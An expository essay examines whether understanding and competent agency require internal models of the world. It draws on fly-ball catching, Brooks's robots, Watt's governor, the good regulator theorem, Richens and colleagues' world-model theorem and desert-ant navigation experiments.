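Alva Noë, who criticises Stanley and Williamson in *Against Intellectualism*, gives an argument that depends less on how skill feels. Following Wittgenstein, Noë takes understanding a concept to be mastery of a technique, which people can exercise in many ways. Someone can show that they understand what a house is by building, painting, living in or talking about one. Noë concludes that perceiving, acting and judging are all ways of understanding in their own right. Many philosophers instead treat judgement, the application of concepts in thought, as basic, and think that perception and action involve understanding only because judgement guides them. But making a judgement about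 dogs already takes skill in using the concept of a dog, so one could just as well argue that skill is basic. The three ways of understanding still depend on one another. For example, it is doubtful that people could know what a tomato is if they could not see, handle or otherwise deal with tomatoes.

One objection is that a stunt performer who is too injured to do a stunt may still know how to do it. Noë replies that a good swimmer with no water to swim in still has the ability to swim. That reply seems right for a performer with a sprained ankle, but it is less convincing for one who will never recover. In that case, an ability-based account would have to appeal to other abilities, such as coaching beginners and spotting their mistakes.

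### Catching a fly ball

A baseball outfielder running to catch a high ball is a case researchers can test. Seville Chapman showed in 1968 that a fielder could catch the ball without working out where it will land. The obvious model-based explanation, by contrast, is that the fielder watches the start of the flight, predicts the landing point and runs there.

Suppose that there is no air resistance, and that the ball starts and finishes at the height of the fielder's eyes. Let v be its horizontal speed, T the length of the flight and t the time since the hit. The ball's height above eye level is then ½gt(T − t), which is zero at the start and at the end. If the fielder is standing at the landing point, the horizontal distance to the ball is v(T − t). Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up. Its tangent is the height divided by the distance:

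tan α = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt/2v.

Since g and v stay the same throughout the flight, tan α rises at a constant rate. A ball that travels horizontally at 20 metres per second for 4 seconds lands 80 metres away. The table gives tan α for fielders who stand still at different distances from the batter.

| Time after the hit | Height of the ball | Fielder at 80 m | Fielder at 70 m | Fielder at 90 m |
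|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14.7 m | 0.245 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 2 seconds | 19.6 m | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 3 seconds | 14.7 m | 0.735 | 1.47 | 0.49 |

For the fielder at 70 metres, who is 10 metres too close, tan α rises by 0.29 in the first second, 0.36 in the second and 0.82 in the third. This acceleration means the ball will pass overhead, so the fielder should back up. For the fielder at 90 metres, the rise slows, so the fielder should run in. *Paradoxical popups* (2008) compares the strategy to keeping the ball in line with an imaginary elevator that starts at home plate.

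The rule also works while the fielder is running. If the fielder at 70 metres moves back at a steady 2.5 metres per second, tan α rises by 0.28 every second, and the fielder reaches the landing point just as the ball does. So a fielder who keeps adjusting speed to hold the rise steady will get to where the ball lands just as it arrives. As *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* points out, the fielder does not have to predict where the ball will be, only move in a way that suits its current motion. The fielder does not need to know v, T or even g, so the same rule would work on the Moon.

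Fielders do seem to run this way. According to *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy*, several studies have found that catchers adjust their speed so that tan α rises at a nearly constant rate. *Paradoxical popups* describes this as the only experimentally supported mechanism for catching balls hit straight at the fielder.

It is less clear whether fielders can also tell where the ball will land. Frank Zaal and Claire Michaels asked people to judge whether approaching virtual balls would pass in front of their heads or behind them, and response times suggested that people were using the acceleration of the ball's image. But people can make that judgement without knowing where the ball will land. Whether they can reach a ball at all also depends on how fast they can run. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, extended Chapman's rule to include fielders'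 top speed and acceleration, and found that people did not use this extended rule to judge whether they could reach a ball.

Some players appear to predict the landing point. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays looked at a ball and then ran to catch it about 145 metres from home plate. According to *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, three authors writing in *Science* in 1995 took this catch to show that good outfielders can predict from the first part of a ball's flight where and when to meet it. One spectacular catch, however, cannot show how fielders normally catch a ball.

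### A test with altered gravity

The best evidence for prediction comes from Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*. They point out that a fielder who knows the size of the ball and the strength of gravity can estimate the length of the flight at the outset. The estimate is

T = 2sω/gθ,

where s is the ball's diameter, θ the angle it takes up in the fielder's view and ω the rate at which the gaze angle is rising. For a football 0.22 metres across and 40 metres away, θ is 0.0055 radians. If ω is 0.43 radians per second, the flight will last about 3.5 seconds. Similar formulas give the landing place, and the fielder can update all these estimates while running.

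In ordinary conditions, this method and Chapman's rule lead to almost the same path. Aguado and López-Moliner therefore put people in virtual reality and made gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker than normal. Anyone who assumed normal gravity when it was 10 per cent stronger would overestimate the flight time by 10 per cent and expect the ball to carry too far. Chapman's rule does not use the strength of gravity, so it would not cause this error.

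The eleven people whose results the researchers analysed did tend to move away from the ball when gravity was stronger, whereas a version of Chapman's rule predicted that they would move towards it. The predictive method fitted their paths best with a weight of about 19 per cent on normal gravity and the rest on the simulated gravity. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and people had to press a button when they thought it was back at eye level. They were about 50 milliseconds late on average, and their errors suggested that they relied more on normal gravity once they could no longer see the ball.

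The experiment was small, the balls landed only 3 metres from where people started, and the participants received no feedback. It still counts against the idea that fielders use only Chapman's rule. It is less clear whether it shows that they have a model of falling. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards the view that their equations describe the information available to fielders, without implying that the brain represents the strength of gravity. Even a fielder who estimates the landing point may be unable to work out what would happen if the ball were heavier or the wind changed, which someone with a fuller model in the strong sense could do.

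The example therefore partly supports the ability-based account. Chapman's mathematics shows that something could run to the right place without working out where that place is, so this ability does not require a model of the flight in the strong sense. The mathematics does not show that human fielders lack such a model.

### Models outside the head

The fielder can see the ball and correct mistakes along the way, but scientists often understand things they can't see, which seems to require something in the head that stands in for those things. This is a problem for enactivists, who explain cognition through a creature's active engagement with its surroundings and deny that at least basic cognition requires inner representations. In *Ecological-Enactive Scientific Cognition*, Rolla and Novaes try to extend the approach to science.

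Rolla and Novaes accept that scientists use models, but regard them as material tools, such as diagrams, laboratory mice and computer programs, which scientists handle to draw conclusions. They argue that these tools don't work by representing their targets. Models of the planets, for example, usually don't show the distances between them to scale. A distorted model often teaches us more than an accurate one, which would be hard to explain if models taught us by representing their targets accurately. They also discuss parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. A parser may classify "bear" as a noun because an article comes before it. People don't recognise words only in this way, but linguists can still use the program to understand how language works.

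The argument from distortion is not decisive. A model of the planets with the wrong distances may still show the planets in the right order, and we use it to learn about the order. The parser also relies on a real regularity about articles and nouns. These tools may therefore be useful because of what they represent correctly, while the distortions make them easier to use.

If Rolla and Novaes are right, understanding planets does not require an internal model of the world. It may still require an external model, such as a diagram, and the ability to use it. Their view also leaves open how a scientist can go home and keep thinking about the problem without the diagram. Rolla and Novaes acknowledge that science involves complex language and sophisticated inferences as well as handling models, and they claim to explain only part of it.

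### Must something inside explain the ability?

The main objection to ability-based accounts is that abilities need explaining. If two people look at 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and only one of them can continue the series, some difference between them must explain why. If the difference is that one has a model of the series, then the model seems to be the understanding itself, and the ability seems to be one of its effects.

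The usual reply is that something can cause understanding without being what understanding is. A car can reach 100 miles an hour because of its engine, but the ability is not the engine, and a car with an electric motor can have the same ability. In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) accepts that representations and inferences are involved in understanding but argues that "'is involved' is not 'is identical'". Stokhof quotes a German saying, "Ohne Phosphor kein Gedanke" ("Without phosphorus, no thought"), which does not imply that thoughts are phosphorus.

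Wittgenstein adds that if understanding were a state of some inner apparatus, we could check for it in two ways, by examining the apparatus or by seeing what the person does. If the results conflicted, we would probably go by what the person does, as we did with the imagined person whose brain contains Newton's law but who constantly misapplies it.

A defender of models can compare understanding to water. People recognised water by its look and taste long before they knew it was H₂O, and a liquid that merely looks and tastes the same is not water. Similarly, we might recognise understanding by what people can do and later discover that it consists in a certain inner structure. The comparison works only if we would deny understanding to someone who had every relevant ability but a different structure. Many people would deny it to Block's look-up machine, but few would deny it to a colleague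 whose brain scan turned out to be unusual.

The reply seems to defeat one argument for the identity thesis, that understanding must be a model because a model explains it. It doesn't refute the necessity thesis, because a model might still be the only thing that could produce the ability. How plausible that is depends on how much ability understanding requires.

An ability must involve more than a single reliable response to count as understanding. Stokhof's watch reminds its owner to stand up every hour, even when the owner is ill in bed. To understand when people ought to stand up, it would have to base its reminders on their circumstances. Bengson similarly argues that a novice and a master may both know how to play the piano, but only the master has a grasp that carries over to a wide range of new situations. An account of understanding as an ability can therefore exclude the watch by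 requiring this kind of flexibility. But an ability that extends to endless new cases seems physically impossible without some compact inner structure, so the more flexibility an account requires, the harder it is to claim that nothing like a model lies behind the ability.

A fielder who had only Chapman's rule would be an intermediate case. The fielder could catch balls of many speeds and heights, under any constant gravity, but could not say where a ball would land or how a headwind would change its path. Stokhof notes that we judge understanding by degrees and against a comparison class, as when we say someone understands something well for a four-year-old. The fielder might therefore understand fly balls well enough for an outfielder, but hardly at all by the standards we apply to a physicist.

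## Must an agent that copes with its environment contain a model of it?

A fielder who follows Chapman's rule doesn't need to predict the ball's path, because they can keep watching the ball. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines on a similar principle. Most mobile robots of the time repeated a cycle in which a program turned camera images into a model of the room, a planner searched the model for a route, and the motors carried out the plan. This was slow, and the model went out of date as soon as somebody moved a chair. Brooks argued that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot doesn't have to store a fact if it can look again whenever it needs it.

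Brooks built robots in layers, each with its own short route from sensors to motors. In an early example, the bottom layer steered the robot away from anything its sonar detected nearby. The layer above made it wander by picking a new direction about every ten seconds, and the top layer made it head for distant parts of the room. A higher layer could override a lower one, but no layer contained a map and no central program collected what the layers had detected. Genghis, a walking robot, worked in a similar way. Any leg that was off the ground swung forward, and the other legs then shifted back slightly, which pushed the body ahead. No part of the robot planned its route or contained a model of the ground in front of it.

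These robots are good evidence that an agent can walk, wander and avoid collisions without a map. It is less clear how far Brooks meant to generalise. Richens and colleagues attribute to Brooks the view that all intelligent behaviour could arise in this way. But a history titled *Intelligence without Representation* quotes Brooks's later complaint that critics took his best-known paper, which has the same title, to rule out representations altogether. Brooks mainly opposed the models that AI researchers then took for granted, which list the objects in the world and track each one. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, thinks robots without a central model of that kind could become fully intelligent, though not conscious.

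Early versions of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from a company that Brooks co-founded, covered a floor by moving in spirals and straight lines and turning when they bumped into something. They needed no floor plan, and new furniture did not disrupt them. But their owners could not send them to the kitchen, which is possible with later Roombas because they build maps. So whether an agent needs a model may depend less on how complicated its surroundings are than on how many different things it must be able to do there.

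### Watt's governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used James Watt's centrifugal governor to argue that minds may not work by representing and computing at all. Factories used the governor to keep steam engines running at a constant speed while the steam pressure and the load changed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, from which hang two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. A linkage connects the arms to the valve that lets in the steam. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, which partly closes the valve and slows the engine. The reverse happens when the engine slows down.

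At a steady speed the arms settle at a fixed angle. If l is the length of an arm, Ω the speed of the spindle in radians per second and θ the angle between the arm and the spindle, then

cos θ = g/lΩ².

With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute and about 60 degrees at 60 turns a minute.

Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one, which would repeatedly measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate from the steam pressure how far to move the valve, and move it. The computational governor would need symbols for speed and pressure, rules for operating on them, and a fixed order of steps. Van Gelder thought that Watt's governor had none of these, and so did not compute, in the sense of transforming symbols according to rules. It has no separate measuring and adjusting steps, because the arms and the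 valve move together, and the engine's speed and the angle of the arms continually change each other. The natural description is a set of differential equations, which give each quantity's rate of change from the present values of all of them. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) proposes, as an open empirical hypothesis, that minds are systems of this general kind.

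An obvious objection is that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. Van Gelder called this misleading, partly because the standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that an explanation can rely on a representation without using the word. The machine has three parts that work on different physical principles. Steam drives the flywheel against the load, rotation raises the arms, and the linkage moves the valve. The valve has no direct contact with the flywheel's speed, so it closes at the right time only because the arms stand in for that speed. Someone who missed this would not understand why the mechanism works. Bechtel cites the computer scientist Allen Newell's definition, on which X designates Y for a process if taking X as input makes the process behave in a way that depends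 on Y. The valve fits this definition because it takes the angle of the arms as input and therefore behaves in a way that depends on the speed.

The arms can also give a wrong reading, like a stuck fuel gauge. If the belt that drives the spindle slips, the arms drop as though the engine had slowed, the valve opens and the engine races. Since Watt put the arms there to respond to the engine's speed, we can call their drop an error. Van Gelder pointed out that the arms lag behind when the speed changes suddenly, so their angle does not always match the speed. This delay does not stop them from being a gauge of the speed.

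The philosopher Anthony Chemero asks what talk of representation adds once we have the equations for the governor. It adds nothing for someone who only wants to predict how the arms will move, but it helps someone who wants to know why this arrangement of parts keeps the speed steady, or which part to repair when the governor fails. Answering those questions requires assigning each part its own job. Van Gelder thought this was also inappropriate for the governor, a claim Bechtel addresses separately in *Dynamics and Decomposition*.

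Bechtel seems right that the governor contains a representation, but this does not give it a model of the engine. The angle of the arms represents only the engine's current speed. Nothing in the governor represents the load, or what would happen if the valve opened further, and this limits how well it can work. Suppose the load increases and stays high. The engine now needs more steam, so the valve must stay further open, which requires the arms to hang lower. They hang lower only if the engine runs more slowly. The governor therefore lets the speed fall a little with every extra load and cannot correct the drop.

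One can write the governor's equations so that it appears to predict the engine's behaviour and reduce its prediction errors. Under this description the governor has a model in the weak sense, meaning one that an observer can recover, but its arms and valve work exactly as before.

### The good regulator theorem

If the governor's faults come from its lack of a model, perhaps a perfect regulator would need one. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claim to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must model the system it regulates. Designers of complex regulators had treated making a model as one method among many. Conant and Ashby added that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

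Their theorem concerns a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to those states, and an outcome that depends on both. They count a regulator as successful to the extent that the outcome varies little, and measure the variation by its entropy,

H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of the outcome z. A room that is at 18 degrees half of the time and at 22 degrees the other half has an entropy of 1 bit. A room that is always at 20 degrees has an entropy of zero, but so does one that is always at 50, so success in this sense need not be success at anything its owner wants.

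A heating regulator illustrates the proof. Suppose that in cold weather it sometimes turns the heating on and sometimes leaves it off, and that the room ends up at a different temperature in each case. It could lower the entropy of the room's temperature by always choosing the response that leads to the more common temperature overall. So a regulator that minimizes entropy never responds to the same state in ways that have different results. If two responses to a state have the same result, the simplest regulator uses only one. The best regulator therefore has exactly one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this correspondence between states and responses a model of the system.

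The good regulator theorem's definition of "model" is broad. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that the regulator has a deterministic policy, meaning that it always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. The policy could even prescribe the same action for every state. Suppose the aim is to keep a bath empty, and the tap may be off, dripping or running. Leaving the plug out works in all three cases, so the theorem would count the open plughole as a model of the tap. Wikipedia's *Good regulator theorem* notes that the correspondence between system and regulator can lose information about the system. In this example it loses all information about the tap, because the plughole is open whatever the tap is doing.

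John Wentworth, whom Richens and colleagues cite for this criticism, proposed a repair in 2021. His regulator sees some data about a system and must decide what to store before it knows which of many goals it will have. If the range of possible goals is wide enough, it must store everything in the data that bears on the system's state, because a later goal might depend on any detail it threw away. Someone who only has to decide whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow can forget everything in the weather forecast except the chance of rain, but someone who might have to sail, dry hay or fly a balloon needs to remember the whole forecast. The argument for a model then rests on the variety of tasks the regulator may face, as it did with the Roomba, rather than on perfect success at one task.

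Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* revisits the theorem using later work on nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics. Computational mechanics is the study of how few internal states are enough to predict a process as well as its past allows. Requiring a model to predict in this way is more demanding than requiring only a list of responses.

### Agents with many goals

The proof by Richens and colleagues also relies on variety. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. An agent that takes action a in state s ends up in state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), called a transition probability. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, and do not change over time. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world-model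 as an approximate list of all the transition probabilities. Anyone with the complete list could simulate the environment, so this is a model of what leads to what, unlike a vacuum cleaner's floor plan that records only the cleaner's current position.

The agent's simplest goals are to bring about some state immediately, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal is a sequence of these, or a choice between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

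Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned. They treat it as a policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns one action. They require only that it is fairly competent, which they measure against the best possible agent because some goals are hard for any agent. The agent has a failure bound of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any policy could have. With δ = 0.1, for example, an agent must achieve a goal at least 54 per cent of the time if the best possible agent would achieve it 60 per cent of the time.

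The theorem says that for any such agent with n greater than 1, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of no more than

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / (n − 1)(1 − δ)].

The table gives this limit for an event with a probability of 0.7.

| Failure bound δ | Depth 21 | Depth 201 | Depth 2,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
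| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Greater competence and longer goals both reduce the error. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must contain an accurate model if it performs that well on long enough goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the limit on the error for δ = 0.1 and depth 201 is also about 0.01. So an agent can be highly competent and still treat an event that happens once in a hundred tries as impossible.

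Older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, show that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it had certain beliefs and were trying to get what it wants. But the beliefs may be false, and one can attribute such beliefs and wants even to an agent that acts purely at random. Richens and colleagues can recover the actual probabilities in the environment because they assume that the agent succeeds.

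### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof relies on giving the agent something like a series of bets. For example, a robot might face a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes and swings shut afterwards. An observer who does not know this figure gives the robot an either-or goal. The robot must either turn left and then push the door ten times, with the door opening at most k times, or turn right and then push it ten times, with the door opening more than k times. Neither the turn nor anything else the robot does can change how often the door opens, so the best it can do is choose the alternative that is more likely to come true. Its first turn shows the observer which one it has chosen.

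| k | Chance that the door opens at most k times | Chance that it opens more than k times | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The observer starts with a low k and raises it by one each time. A perfect robot turns right until k reaches 7 and then turns left. It switches at the median number of openings, so with ten pushes the probability must be between about 0.64 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes it would switch at 70, and the range would shrink to between 0.694 and 0.704. With only one push, the observer would learn only whether the probability was above or below a half. Longer goals therefore give a more accurate model. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and result, the observer can fill in the whole list.

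A less competent robot would give the observer a rougher estimate. Suppose its failure bound is 0.5, so that it need only do half as well as a perfect robot. When k is 6, turning left succeeds 35 per cent of the time, which is more than half the perfect robot's 65 per cent, so the robot may turn either way. The same is true when k is 7. When k is 5 or 8, the wrong turn would fall below the standard. This robot could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8.

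The example also shows how unusual these goals are. Few everyday tasks require a door to open at most six times out of ten. The goals are more like questions about probability, which the robot answers by turning, and assuming that it answers them well is close to assuming that it has the information the observer is looking for. The theorem is still informative, because it establishes how much accuracy a given degree of competence requires, and the proof needs only about n such goals for each probability. But it applies only to agents with this kind of competence. Watt's governor has one fixed task, and Genghis can't be given goals of this kind, so neither is a counterexample.

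Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With the longest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 after 500 steps and 0.031 after 10,000. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. This makes the result look less fragile than its assumptions suggest. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but it is no evidence that agents of other designs use models.

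### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful limit for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that none is possible for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Suppose a robot faces two doors, and its only goal is for one of them to open on the next push. It can choose perfectly if it knows which door is more likely to open, even if it doesn't know how likely. If it always chooses the left door, the probabilities for left and right might be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01, or exactly equal. An observer learns at most how the doors rank, and cannot rule out any value for either probability.

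Rankings are not enough when the robot has to plan further ahead. Suppose it can leave the building through one door that opens 70 per cent of the time, or through two more reliable doors in a row, with one push at each. If the two doors each open 80 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the robot should take the single door. If they each open 90 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.81, so it should take the two doors. The individual doors rank the same in both cases, so only a robot whose choices somehow reflect the numbers will choose correctly in both.

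Brooks's approach and the theorem therefore apply to different tasks. An agent can respond well from moment to moment without a model of what leads to what, but it needs one, at least in the weak sense, to handle a wide range of multi-step goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases and shows that simpler goals are enough.

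In the simpler version, the robot must either turn left and get the door to open several times in a row, or turn right and have it stay shut several times in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.7, the chance that it opens three times in a row is 0.343, the chance that it opens four times in a row is 0.240, and the chance that it stays shut once is 0.3. A perfect robot will therefore turn left if it needs three openings, and right if it needs four, when the alternative is the door staying shut once. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.68 and 0.72. Cifuentes proves that with goals of this form the error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, as long as the agent has a fixed policy and a failure bound below a half.

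The same condition on failure is necessary for random policies, but for a different reason. A robot that chooses its turns by tossing a coin does at least half as well as the best possible robot, yet an observer learns nothing from its choices. If the failure bound is below a half, the robot has to favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large, and an observer who knows how often it turns each way can find the point where its preference changes. The estimate is less accurate than for a robot with a fixed policy. With a hundred pushes, a probability of 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.07 instead of 0.05. Cifuentes compares random policies to randomized algorithms, which often solve a problem with less insight into it than a deterministic method needs. But a competent agent still needs the information, even if it acts randomly.

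More strangely, the theorem still holds if the agent sees only part of the state, and even if every state looks the same to it. Suppose the robot is blindfolded and wanders around the building at random. It will eventually push the door, and later push it again, without knowing it. The goals have no deadline, so wandering works as well as any other method, and the only decision that matters is the first turn. For the robot to make that decision well, its policy must still reflect how often the door opens.

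Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive and attributes it to how the theorem defines goals. The goals concern the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If they concerned only what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to contain the transition probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent had to act quickly.

Richens and colleagues say that a general agent must have *learned* a model of its environment, but the proof concerns only the finished policy, not how the agent came to have it. The blindfolded robot may have learned about the door before it put on the blindfold, or its designer may have built the information in. The robot also cannot find the door on purpose, even though it contains an accurate estimate of how often the door opens. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what we would ordinarily call coping with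 an environment.

### Does the agent use the model?

In the door example, the observer chooses the goals, notices where the robot switches and divides 7 by 10, while the robot only turns left or right. The robot might decide by estimating the probability and calculating the chances, but the theorem would apply equally to a robot containing only a list of goals and the right moves for each. Like LOOK-UP's table of distances, the list would contain a model only in the weak sense, a limit that Richens and colleagues accept.

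A defender of models can reply that no robot could store such a list of separate answers, because the number of goals grows extremely fast with depth. Even with two states, two actions and goals of depth 3, there are more than 10¹²⁰⁰ ways to combine either-or goals. As with Block's conversation machine, anything that fits inside the universe would need a compact way to generate the answers. Together with the theorem, this makes it likely that a truly general agent has some compact inner structure that carries information about transition probabilities and guides its choices.

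That is a plausible argument for something more than a weak model, but it depends on the agent being competent at an enormous range of goals. The proof uses only a small number of goals for each probability, and a short list could cover those. A compact structure also need not be one that the agent can run forwards to see what would happen. Researchers would have to look inside the agent to find out whether it is.

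The difference affects whether a model can explain what an agent does. Richens and colleagues describe learning a competent policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a model. If so, saying that an agent contains a model in the weak sense mostly redescribes its competence without explaining what produces it. A model in the strong sense would explain that, and could exist even in an agent that performs badly. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might have learned a great deal about its environment but make mistakes when it plans, in which case their method could miss what it has learned.

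So the theorem supports a limited version of the necessity thesis. If understanding an environment requires competence at a wide range of multi-step goals in it, then it also requires a weak model of that environment. Someone with an ability-based account of understanding can accept this, because anything with that competence also has the model.

It is harder to argue in the other direction, from the model to understanding. The list of transition probabilities can be used to answer some counterfactual questions, such as how likely the door would be to open if the robot pushed it. But it doesn't show why the door sticks or what would happen if somebody oiled the hinges. It can even leave open which feature of the world causes which. Richens and colleagues show that when two features of a state change at the same moment, the same probabilities are almost always compatible with either one causing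 the other. An agent could have the complete list for a world with barometers, and be perfect at every goal, without containing anything that settles whether air pressure moves the needle or the reverse.

An earlier theorem, proved by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt in 2024, shows that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in its environment. A robot that kept choosing well after someone oiled the hinges, jammed the lock or held the barometer's needle still would need to contain more information than one that could pursue any goal in a building that never changed. Its abilities would also be much closer to what is needed to pass Woodward's test. But perhaps only an observer could read the causal model, so this theorem too leaves open whether the agent could use it to work out what would happen.

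## What do ants know about where they are?

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. A friend shown an unlabelled sketch of its path might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope, or of a boat sailing upwind between islands. The path is irregular and hard to describe, but Simon argues that its complexity comes from the beach. Another small creature with the same home might well leave a similar track, and so might a machine of the same size with a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round anything it can't cross. Simon concludes that the ant, considered as something that behaves, is "quite simple".

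Simon makes the same claim about human beings, but he prefers to count most of what people remember as part of the environment they adapt to. That makes the claim easier to defend, because any model of the world that a person has learned would then count as part of the environment.

Simon's ant, like Brooks's robots, deals with obstacles as it meets them. But avoiding obstacles isn't enough to get it home, and Simon grants that the ant has "a general sense of where home lies". In desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis*, that sense is quite precise. *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on the flat salt pans of Tunisia, where it searches alone for insects and other small creatures that have died in the heat. It may wander more than a hundred metres from its nest, an inconspicuous hole in the ground, before it finds one. Then it runs home in a nearly straight line. Unlike a baseball fielder, who can keep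 watching the ball, the ant can't see the nest or anything near it for most of the way.

### Keeping a running total

The ant finds its way by path integration, keeping a running total of its own movements that gives it the direction and distance back to the start. According to *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), the ant uses light from the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind to track direction, and its strides and the flow of the ground past its eyes to track distance.

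Suppose an ant leaves the nest and walks 30 metres north, 20 metres east and 14.1 metres north-east. If each leg has length dᵢ and compass bearing φᵢ, measured clockwise from north, the ant ends up

x = Σ dᵢ sin φᵢ metres east of the nest and y = Σ dᵢ cos φᵢ metres north of it.

| Leg of the journey | Added to the east | Added to the north | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m north | 0 | 30 | 0 east, 30 north |
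| 20 m east | 20 | 0 | 20 east, 30 north |
| 14.1 m north-east | 10 | 10 | 30 east, 40 north |

The nest is now 30 metres to the west and 40 metres to the south. The straight line home is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres long and points about 37 degrees west of south. Biologists call this length and direction the home vector. As the ant runs home the vector shrinks, and when it reaches zero the ant starts searching for the entrance in widening loops.

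The ant's brain could use these two coordinates or any other quantities that carry the same information. One long-standing proposal is that a ring of connected nerve cells carries this information, and researchers have found suitable ring-like circuits in the insect brain.

The total takes up no more memory after a long journey than after a short one, but it doesn't include the route. An ant that walked 30 metres east and then 40 metres north would have the same total as the ant in the table.

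### Stilts and stumps

In 2006 biologists from Ulm and Zurich tested whether desert ants measure distance by their strides. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder they lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles, and shortened others' by cutting them off halfway down the shin. Then they put each ant, with a piece of food, into a parallel channel and noted where it stopped running straight and began to search for the nest. They later returned these ants to the nest and tested them again after they had walked to the feeder on their modified legs. The table gives the median distance for each group of 25 ants.

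| | First test: legs altered at the feeder | Second test: legs altered before setting out |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal legs | 10.20 m | not applicable |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

In the first test, the ants walked out on normal legs and returned on stilts or stumps. They took about the same number of strides on the way back, so the ants on stilts went too far and the ants on stumps stopped well short. In the second test, each ant's strides were equally long in both directions, and the errors disappeared.

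The size of the errors is harder to explain by stride length. High-speed video of other ants showed that normal strides averaged 13.0 millimetres, strides on stilts 14.8 and strides on stumps 8.6. From these figures alone, the ants on stilts should have stopped at about 11.6 metres and the ants on stumps at just under 7. The researchers raised the prediction for stilts to 14.25 metres by assuming that these ants ran at 0.48 metres per second, which lengthens the stride, but the ants actually averaged 0.29. A follow-up in 2007 compared strides at the same stepping rate and reported better agreement. The direction of the errors is still hard to explain unless strides contribute to the ants' estimate of distance. Energy use can't be the explanation, for example, since ants judge distances accurately whatever load they carry.

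The experiment also shows the limits of Simon's hypothesis. The ants on stilts and the ants on stumps stopped more than 9 metres apart, and their surroundings can't explain the difference, because the channel was straight, featureless and the same for every ant.

### Ants that run away from their own nest

The running total can lead an ant away from the nest even when the ant is at the entrance. According to Voegeli and colleagues, ants that researchers carry from a feeder to the nest entrance do not go in. In one experiment the feeder was 8 metres south of the nest, so an ant that had just reached it had a home vector pointing 8 metres north. The researchers released 15 such ants within 2 centimetres of the entrance, near the smell of the nest, its small landmarks and nestmates running in and out. The ants ran north and began searching for the nest about 8 metres away from it. One stumbled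 into the hole, but hurried out again and ran north like the rest.

The researchers then tested what would reset the total. They kept 20 ants for five minutes in small dark cages in the nest entrance, where the ants could touch the walls and their nestmates. When the cages opened, 16 still ran north. Only going fully inside the nest reset the total. The researchers forced another 20 ants into the nest, and the 17 that came out within six hours headed south towards the feeder.

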